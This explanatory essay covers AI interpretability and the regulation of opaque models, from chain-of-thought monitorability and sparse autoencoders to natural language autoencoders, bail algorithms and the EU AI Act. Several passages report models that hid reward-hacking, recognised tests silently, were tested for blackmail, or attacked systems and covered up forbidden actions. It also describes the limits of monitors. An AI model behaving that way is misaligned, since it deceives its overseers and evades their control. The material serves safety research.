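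Using a smaller model that writes more tokens takes more computing when the model runs, and often slightly lowers capability. OpenAI calls this the *monitorability tax*. A transformer performs about two operations per weight for each token it writes. With invented sizes, a model with 100 billion weights that writes 1,000 tokens needs about 200 trillion operations. One with 20 billion weights that writes 10,000 tokens needs about 400 trillion, and its user probably waits longer.

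OpenAI's evidence for the tax is preliminary. The company trained each model only once, and one was a clear outlier. It also measured capability on mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects it had used in training, so the tax could be different in other subjects.

An earlier paper, *CoT Monitoring*, used the same phrase for a different trade-off. It found that rewarding a model for reasoning that looked acceptable improved its behaviour at first, but too much of this training made the reasoning less honest. Developers who want to keep the reasoning informative may therefore have to give up some of the benefit of training on it directly.

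Training a model to reason more briefly saves money on tokens but can make its reasoning harder to monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in this way. On a set of hard science questions, its monitorability, which a language model graded from 0 to 4, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then trained it again to make its reasoning more informative. The second training rewards reasoning that makes the model's answer more likely than it is, on average, after several different chains of thought for the same question. If the answer is just as likely after any of them, the reasoning is uninformative and earns no reward. On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%.

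Developers also cannot count on better models being easier to understand. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between capability and monitorability. In one small model, better performance at mathematics was associated with less monitorable mathematical reasoning.

The most drastic way to shorten a model's written reasoning is to eliminate it and have the model pass its intermediate results from one step to the next as lists of numbers, called *hidden vectors*. This lets each step pass on more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 65,536. But nobody can read such a list directly, so a company that switched to this design to make its model faster would leave people with only the model's actions and answers to monitor. Monitoring those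 alone worked much less well in the tests by Guan and colleagues.

### How close these designs are to the leading models

Written reasoning is the only one of these approaches that has been used at the scale of the leading models. OpenAI has published results from its full set of monitorability tests for models from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and has released some of the tests for other developers to use. But companies adopted written reasoning because it improves answers, and its legibility is largely a side effect that later designs could remove.

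Steerling is far behind the leading models. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the concept layer would make up less than 1% of the weights in a model as big as those, so its size would not rule out a larger version. But it is uncertain whether the named concepts could cover what a model that large learns.

Weight-sparse transformers are even further from replacing dense models. Gao and colleagues hope to build them up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and to study whether the circuits found in them also occur in dense models. They have also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a translator between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. This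 preliminary result suggests that a sparse model too weak to replace a dense one might still help people understand it.

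## Language models explained after training

Most researchers who try to understand language models study them with separate tools and leave the model unchanged, so it loses no capability or accuracy. The tools require computing and labour, though, and their explanations can be incomplete or wrong. LIME and SHAP also work after training, but they change a model's inputs and record its outputs, while the methods below use the numbers inside it.

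Researchers call the numbers in a token's list its *activations*. Because of superposition, reading them one at a time reveals little.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites an activation list as a short set of concepts. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, save the activations from one layer, and train the autoencoder on them. Its *encoder* turns the activations, x, into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its *decoder* then tries to rebuild x from z:

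$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and the decoder holds the pattern of activations that the feature stands for. Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the features' values, which penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once.

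Suppose an autoencoder is trained on the invented model that stores cooking, tennis and tax in two neurons. It has learned those three patterns as its features, with all the constants at zero. A text about tennis sets the neurons to −0.5 and 0.87. The encoder gives tennis a value of 1 and the other two 0, and the decoder rebuilds the neurons' values exactly. For a text about both cooking and tennis, the encoder correctly gives tax 0, but it gives cooking and tennis 0.5 each instead of 1, so the rebuilt values are half as large as they should be.

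The penalty also makes feature values somewhat too low. If a single feature should have the value 1, training minimizes (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.1, the feature's value is 0.95. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest features for each token. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens of text. In some of their experiments, up to 90% of features stopped responding to anything, but they reduced this to 7% in the largest autoencoder.

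A low training loss does not guarantee that the features mean anything. An autoencoder with unlimited features could assign a separate feature to every activation list. It would then rebuild each list perfectly from a single feature, but that feature would only identify the list.

To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages where it has its highest values and looks for a common pattern. Nobody can do this for millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write the labels and then scores them. A label that is too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an earlier method gave the label "stop" a high score. If such a feature responds 50 times in a text that contains "stop" 1,000 times, the label covers all 50 responses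 but is wrong about the other 950 occurrences. OpenAI acknowledged in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that many features had no clear pattern and that there was no good way to check the interpretations.

A stronger test is to change a feature and see what the model does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with similar features in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the features they had labelled "Texas" and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the labels were wrong.

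### How much an autoencoder misses

Gao and colleagues measured how much their autoencoder missed by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. With this change, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a measure that earlier researchers had used. That measure compares the damage from using the rebuilt activations with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if the model's prediction loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the rebuilt activations, and rises to 13.1 with zeros, the autoencoder has recovered 10.9 of 11.1 points, or 98.2%. But language models improve so slowly with extra training that lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 could take several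 times as much computing.

This result is now dated, since both GPT-4 and the autoencoder are more than two years old. Researchers have measured the losses from later methods in other ways.

### Tracing a sum

An autoencoder shows what a model represents at one layer, but not how the model uses it. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, published a way to trace the steps in *Circuit Tracing*. Its results are diagrams called *attribution graphs*, which the researchers build as follows:

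1. Train a *transcoder*, a relative of the autoencoder whose features imitate the work of the model's neurons. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the results of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. Copy the way its attention layers moved information between tokens, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. The substitute now gives exactly the original's answer.
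3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature.
4. Remove the features and connections that hardly affect the answer. This usually cuts the number of features to about a tenth and the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. Group features with similar roles, and name the groups.

In the third step, a feature's contribution to the next feature is its value times the weight of the connection. A feature with a value of 2 and a connection weight of 0.6 adds 1.2 to the next feature. People can read the contributions for a single prompt much as they read the points in the pneumonia model, although the weights can change with the next prompt.

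When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two main paths working in parallel.

| Path | What it detects in the numbers | How it combines them | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Near 36, near 60 | Near 36 plus near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Ends in 6, ends in 9 | 6 plus 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Of the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, which is the model's answer.

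The features in the third column work like entries in a memorized addition table. The model needs them because a feature adds up its inputs and responds if the total is above a threshold, so no single feature can pick out, directly from the digits, only the pairs that add up to 5. Such a feature would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the inputs for those two sums, taken together, are the same as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

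The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same logic, so the graph does not capture everything.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a second test on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, and the graph contained the same feature for 6 plus 9. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that they had understood the feature, because nothing in the citation looks like a sum.

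They also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph showed no sign of that method. The model had learned to describe addition from human explanations, but it had developed a different method of adding during training.

### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successful examples, and even those show only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word before starting the line that would end with it, but the researchers found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined.

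The transcoder is also an imperfect copy. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5% for a small research model with 18 layers. Without the corrections in step 2, the substitute for the small model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. That test left out tokens that were easy for the original to predict, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The corrections make the substitute's outputs match the original's, but they have no interpretation and don't guarantee that the substitute computes those outputs in the same way.

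The first graphs also did not explain why the model's attention moved information from one token to another, only what information it moved. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this explanation in July with *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

Interpreting the graphs also takes a lot of labour. Even a trimmed graph can have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that grouped the features well enough. *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process, from tracing to labelling. It was tested on questions like the one about Dallas, which people had already worked out by hand, so it is not yet clear how well it works on behaviour that nobody understands. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions of the manual work by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind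 and EleutherAI.

### Probes and Google DeepMind's change of course

A *probe* is a much simpler tool. To detect harmful requests, for example, a researcher collects activations from harmful and harmless ones and fits a set of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that

$$w \cdot x + b$$

is positive for the harmful requests and negative for the rest. This is the same kind of model as logistic regression, with activations as the inputs. It costs almost nothing to run. But it needs labelled examples, so it can find only what somebody has thought to look for. Autoencoders promised to discover concepts without labels, and many researchers hoped their features would also make better detectors.

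In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested detectors of harmful requests on kinds of request that were missing from the training data. If sparse autoencoder features captured the true concept of harm, detectors that used them should have done better on these unfamiliar cases. Simple probes beat them, and the team made research on autoencoders a lower priority. One task can't show that autoencoders are useless, but this one was a fair test of a benefit that people had claimed for them.

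In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the team's move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

### Anthropic's change of course

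Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly at a full account of how models work, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text have progressed faster.

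Lindsey also gives two reasons for urgency. The first is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The second is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

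### How activations become text

The best-documented of these tools is the *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA has a few paragraphs of text between its encoder and decoder, where an ordinary autoencoder has a list of features. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a list of activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* predicts the original list from the description alone.

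As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation list really encodes, so nobody can grade the descriptions directly. Training grades them by how well the reconstructor does. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

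An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because the model has never processed late-layer activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions.

The two copies could score well by developing a private code, in which the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

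They also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the line began. The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

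Other methods also put activations into words. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about them. But the question can itself suggest an answer, and when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar models, rewording the questions changed the models' scores by as much as 10%. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses one fixed linear calculation per layer to list the concepts a model represents there. This list gives less detail than a paragraph of text.

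### What the translations have found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The NLA's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied, often without any plausible clue in the question. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

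NLAs can also show that a model recognises a test when its text doesn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and checked whether any description mentioned an evaluation. The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's text never mentioned a test. For comparison, they ran it on 50 real coding sessions, and it flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

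The hardest test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly. With an NLA, the agent could sometimes discover the cause without seeing any of the training data. Autoencoders did not reliably help. When the agent could search the part of the training data that described the flaws, it did well by searching alone, and adding the NLA did not improve its results.

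### Why Anthropic does not rely on them

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but the tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

NLAs make false statements at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce it. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred over several tokens rather than appearing once. A reader can check claims about the text against the text itself, but not a claim that the model was planning to deceive someone. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it may infer things that the activations don't contain.

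NLA explanations can also miss things. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer responses than a reader of the model's own text did, because it covered only 50 tokens of each response, which ran to thousands. Covering every token would take a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each one it describes, so a 10,000-token conversation would need five million. Some information, such as the hidden trigger of a backdoor planted in a model, may be impossible to express in words.

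When a problem is rare, a monitor's false alarms can far outnumber the real cases it catches. If one conversation in 10,000 involves real deception, a monitor that catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 4% of the rest raises over 400 false alarms for each case it catches. Such a monitor could select conversations for closer inspection, but it could not be trusted to block conversations on its own.

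### Is explanation falling behind?

Two of the leading teams have stopped making full explanation their main goal, which is the strongest evidence that explanation is falling behind. Larger models also seem harder to explain. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model needs a larger autoencoder to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly as the autoencoder grows. The table lists the fidelity figures for the methods above.

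| Method | Language model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 2024 | GPT-4 | Training compute of an equally good model | 10% of GPT-4's |
| Transcoder, 2025 | 18-layer research model | Same next token as the original | 50% |
| Transcoder, 2025 | 18-layer research model | Reconstruction error | 11.5% |
| Transcoder, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Reconstruction error | 21.7% |
| NLA, 2026 | Three Claude models | Variance left unexplained | 20–40% |

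The two transcoder errors can be compared, unlike most of these figures. The error was nearly twice as high for Haiku as for the small model, even though Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features and the small model's had 10 million.

Other researchers think language models were never as unreadable as people assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the forum writer testingthewaters (2026), discusses the company Goodfire's claims that most neurons have a single identifiable role and that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raises a model's loss by only 2.9%. If these claims are right, researchers may not need autoencoders to find readable parts. OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

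One early estimate was that a language model's loss is inversely proportional to its training compute raised to the power 0.05. At that rate, a 2.9% rise in loss makes a model about as good as one trained with 56% of the compute. That is much better than the 10% for GPT-4's autoencoder, though the two tests removed different things from different models. As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' models, and researchers originally wanted to explain harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. In those situations, a neuron with one clear role in ordinary text may do something else.

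The NLAs are better evidence that explanation can keep up with more capable models, because they worked on Opus 4.6, a leading model when Anthropic released it. A verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so a more capable model may also produce a more capable verbalizer. Of the three NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained known information. However, it had the lowest reconstruction score, and the researchers had not trained all three equally.

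Full explanation seems to be falling behind, while tools for answering particular questions about a model are improving quickly. It is less certain that people can trust a copy of a deceptive model to describe that model honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think such a copy might be trustworthy, because training rewards the verbalizer for describing the activations completely, including anything the original model would conceal. The hidden-motive test gives this some support, since its verbalizer started as a copy of a model trained to conceal its aim and still described that aim in plain words.

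## Rules that restrict unexplainable systems, and what they cost

Nobody can yet fully explain a large neural network, so lawmakers and regulators have to decide what people may use one for in the meantime. They can ban a system until somebody can explain it, require its users to give reasons on request, or allow it on conditions that don't involve explanation.

### Making systems wait

*AI in the UK*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took the strictest position. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks until someone found a solution. It also wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to require more transparent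 kinds of AI, even if they were less accurate.

This rule would still allow an opaque model to recommend films. In medicine, it would probably allow the pneumonia model, with its editable curves, but would delay the use of Mirai, the mammogram model. The committee set no limit on how long such a delay could last.

Its witnesses disagreed about whether such a rule was sensible. Some thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers, whose reasoning can also be impenetrable. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh preferred to license critical systems that pass standardised tests, however they work. The law professor Chris Reed would accept a system that nobody can explain in advance if society gains a lot from it and can compensate the people it harms, but not if it puts fundamental rights at risk. On that view, an opaque system might be allowed to drive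 a delivery van, since an insurer can pay for any damage to other cars, but not to decide who goes to prison.

The UK government did not accept the committee's rule. Its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) argued that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the use of AI in health care and so deny patients an important part of their treatment. The health department expected many of the most important uses, including diagnosis, to rely on deep learning. It preferred to explain such systems with counterfactuals and lists of how much each input counted. Neither the committee nor the government estimated how many patients the rule would harm or protect.

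The newsletter Hyperdimensional suggests that a wait for complete explanations might never end. It compares neural networks to markets and evolution, which find what works by trial and error without anybody designing the result, and predicts that rules expecting perfect explainability are "unlikely to age well". The analogy doesn't prove that full explanation is impossible, but eight years after the committee's report nobody can fully explain a large network, so the delay would still be in force.

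### Estimating the cost of a ban

A rough estimate of what a ban costs needs three numbers:

$$\text{cost} = (\text{opaque system's performance} - \text{best permitted alternative's}) \times \text{decisions} \times \text{stakes}$$

The stakes are what one better decision is worth, such as a cure or the money saved by avoiding a bad loan.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posed the best-known example on Twitter in 2020. In it, a cancer patient must choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hinton asked whether people wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal. If 10,000 patients a year need the operation, banning the AI surgeon would mean 1,000 fewer cures a year.

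The answer changes if somebody builds an interpretable system that cures 89%.

| Best permitted alternative | Cure rate | Cures lost per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Human surgeon | 80% | 1,000 |
| Interpretable system | 89% | 100 |

With an interpretable system available, the ban does a tenth as much harm, and patients still do much better than they would with the human surgeon. Cynthia Rudin and Joanna Radin made this objection before Hinton posted his question, in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). They describe a conference audience that had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% chance of killing the patient and an opaque robot with a 2% chance. All but one person voted for the robot. Rudin and Radin asked why the robot had to be opaque.

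That objection holds only if the interpretable system exists or somebody can build it soon. If it takes three years to develop, a ban that starts today means 3,000 fewer cures in that time. Allowing the opaque surgeon in the meantime avoids that loss but gives developers less reason to build the interpretable one.

A one-point gap is also hard to measure. A trial would need about 15,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 89%, so most hospitals would have to choose without knowing whether the opaque system was better.

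### Judges, algorithms and short rules

The best-known estimate from real decisions concerns bail. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. At the time of the study, state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained boosted trees to predict that risk from age, the current charge and the defendant's record, using about 555,000 cases from 2008 to 2013.

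Comparing the model with the judges was hard because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. The researchers partly solved this by using differences in leniency between judges, who get cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 83 of every 100 defendants and stricter ones release 73. The researchers start with the lenient judges' 83 and count as jailed the ten the model rates riskiest. Since all 83 were released, court records show whether the remaining 73 came back, and the researchers can compare them with the 73 whom the stricter judges released. In one comparison, using the model would have matched the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates while jailing only about half as many extra people.

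They then simulated replacing the judges' decisions entirely with the model's. The model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. For every 100,000 defendants, that means roughly 2,800 fewer missed dates or 11,000 fewer people in jail. They also found that the model could reduce racial disparities in jailing while keeping these gains.

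The full simulation is less certain than the comparison between judges. It assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. If the judges noticed something the records leave out, such as family who came to court to support the defendant, the estimate is too high. It also assumes that judges follow the model. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that when Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits. An estimate of what a ban would sacrifice should therefore be based on how well people perform with the system, which may be much worse than how the system performs alone.

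The loss from banning *opaque* models would also be smaller than these gains, because a judge could use a readable model instead. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) builds such a model by picking a few inputs, fitting a regression to them and rounding the weights to small whole numbers. For bail, the model needs only the defendant's age and number of previously missed court dates, so a judge can add up the points without a computer. It did much better than judges and about as well as a random forest that used all the available inputs. The method gave similar results on 22 other decision problems.

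Jung and colleagues used different court records, so their study doesn't show what share of the New York gain a short rule would capture. If it captured 90%, a ban on opaque models would lead to 280 more missed court dates per 100,000 defendants, while a ban on all algorithms would lead to 2,800 more. Rule lists matched COMPAS in Florida, which also suggests that banning only opaque models would add few missed court dates.

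### What it costs to allow opaque systems

The formula leaves out what people lose when they use a system they cannot inspect, including losses from errors that nobody notices. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning from insurance supervisors that an opaque model might underprice risks without anyone detecting it, which would eventually damage the insurer's finances. The pneumonia network might have sent asthmatics home even though its results on held-out patients would have looked excellent.

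To include such errors, suppose there is a probability q that the opaque system has a hidden flaw, which people would have found and removed in a readable one, and that the flaw lowers performance by h. The opaque system is worth allowing only if

$$\text{measured advantage} > q \times h$$

Suppose a possible flaw in the AI surgeon would reduce its cure rate by five percentage points. Its ten-point advantage over the human surgeon is large enough to outweigh the flaw even if the flaw is certain. Its one-point advantage over the interpretable system disappears once the chance of the flaw reaches 20%. If people would notice the flaw in the interpretable system only half the time, that threshold rises to 40%. The case for restriction therefore depends heavily on how well people find mistakes in interpretable models. The experiments with apartment prices suggest that ordinary users do this badly,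 though experts who inspect the whole model in advance may do better.

A second loss is the chance to appeal. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions when obscure algorithms make them. Appeals could compensate for lower accuracy. Suppose an opaque model gets 10,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong and a readable one gets 11,000 wrong. The readable model makes up the difference if its reasons help people overturn an extra 1,000 mistakes, or one in eleven of its errors. This is plausible where most mistakes are wrong refusals, but less so where they are wrong approvals, because people rarely appeal against getting a loan.

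The third loss is that organizations using the same model all make the same mistakes. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers, and their mistakes are independent. A good borrower who applies to all five has about one chance in 100,000 of getting only refusals. If all five use the same model, the chance is one in ten. A shared readable model would cause the same problem, but outsiders could find the mistake by reading the model, and a single correction would fix it at all five banks.

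### Reasons on request in the EU

The EU's AI Act is meant to reduce these losses without banning opaque models. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must cover the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable". A company can probably use an opaque model and still comply if it documents the model well.

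Another provision, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, gives people the right to an explanation. A person can ask for one when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions in which a human took part. That matters because few highly significant decisions are fully automated, as the researcher Michael Veale told the Lords committee.

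The right covers only the uses listed in one annex to the Act, except critical infrastructure. It also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, as other laws partly do for refused borrowers. Software that reads mammograms normally falls under the rules for regulated products instead of that annex, so a woman who gets a high score from a model like Mirai would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

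The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission had warned that implementation problems could put key parts of the Act at risk.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026 under the timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

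Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin may remain exempt for much longer, because the Act covers them only after a significant change to their design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private bank that installs an opaque model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for as long as it makes no significant change to the design. This might encourage the bank to keep an old model after better ones appear, including more readable ones.

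The Act does not ban opaque models, so the formula gives no direct loss of accuracy. Organisations must still pay for documentation and for staff who can answer requests. Companies that switch to readable models to avoid legal trouble may also lose accuracy. In benchmarks, the gap is a few percentage points on many tabular datasets and close to zero on some noisy ones.

### Whether explanations deliver what the law promises

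A right to an explanation is of little use if the explanations are bad. Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* that post-hoc explanations often fail to do three things that explanations are meant to do in law.

First, people want to know what to do next. Two post-hoc methods can explain the same decision differently and so give a refused borrower different advice. Second, people want the actual reasons. Canada's proposed Bill C-27 would have required companies to state the reasons or main factors that led to a prediction, but a post-hoc method may produce factors that had nothing to do with it. Babic and Cohen call such methods "insincere-by-design". A manager is insincere in the same way if he rejects a job applicant on instinct and then asks an assistant to come up with a justification.

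Third, people use reasons to decide whether to blame somebody. A job applicant has cause for resentment if she was rejected because of her race, but not if she lost to a better-qualified candidate. If the explanation does not show which happened, she can't tell whether her anger is justified. The models built to fool LIME and SHAP show that this can happen, since they used race but gave explanations that hid it.

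Babic and Cohen propose using interpretable models instead, such as linear regressions and shallow decision trees, where the calculation itself shows the reasons for the output. They accept that these models will sometimes be less accurate, which in medicine could mean worse diagnoses. They would rather have lawmakers choose openly between accuracy and interpretability than believe that explanation methods have removed the need to choose.

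Interpretable models solve the problem of sincerity. They only partly solve the problem of conflicting reasons because, as Hoadley noted, equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. Lenders could still give different reasons, though each would describe its own model correctly. A reader can see that a model used a postcode, but not whether its designers chose it to stand in for race, so assigning blame may still require an investigation.

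The argument is also weaker against counterfactuals that a lender has tested on the real model than against LIME. If an applicant wants to know whether clearing her debt would get her the loan, a tested counterfactual is as useful as a scorecard. But it may leave out a factor she would need to know about to judge whether the lender discriminated.

### Exemptions for banks

Bank supervisors already expect banks to understand the models they rely on, and some rules are very strict. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a supplier's model must not be treated as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. That would be hard for many firms elsewhere. In a British survey, half of the responding financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it.

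Pérez-Cruz and colleagues work with the Financial Stability Institute, which helps supervisors around the world and is part of the Bank for International Settlements. They suggest that supervisors first ask banks to justify any complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could let the bank use it even though it falls somewhat short of the usual standard of explanation. The bank would have to accept safeguards:

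- Frequent tests, including by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable results.
- Continuous monitoring, careful control of data and human oversight.
- Automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions.
- Readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it develops a serious fault.

Such a comparison would provide the first number in the cost formula, which the Lords committee never asked for. The paper doesn't specify how large an improvement has to be, and a small one can be valuable when there are many decisions. If a bank makes a million loans a year and a better model prevents bad decisions on 0.2% of them, at €5,000 each, the bank saves €10 million. The bank will count its own losses, but an applicant who is wrongly refused may lose more than the bank does, and the estimate would include her loss only if the supervisor insisted.

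A circuit breaker can stop a model that suddenly refuses everybody, but it would not have caught the asthma pattern, which was stable and caused no unusual behaviour. Someone would have to look for that kind of error, for example by asking doctors or loan officers to examine groups whose scores seem too good.

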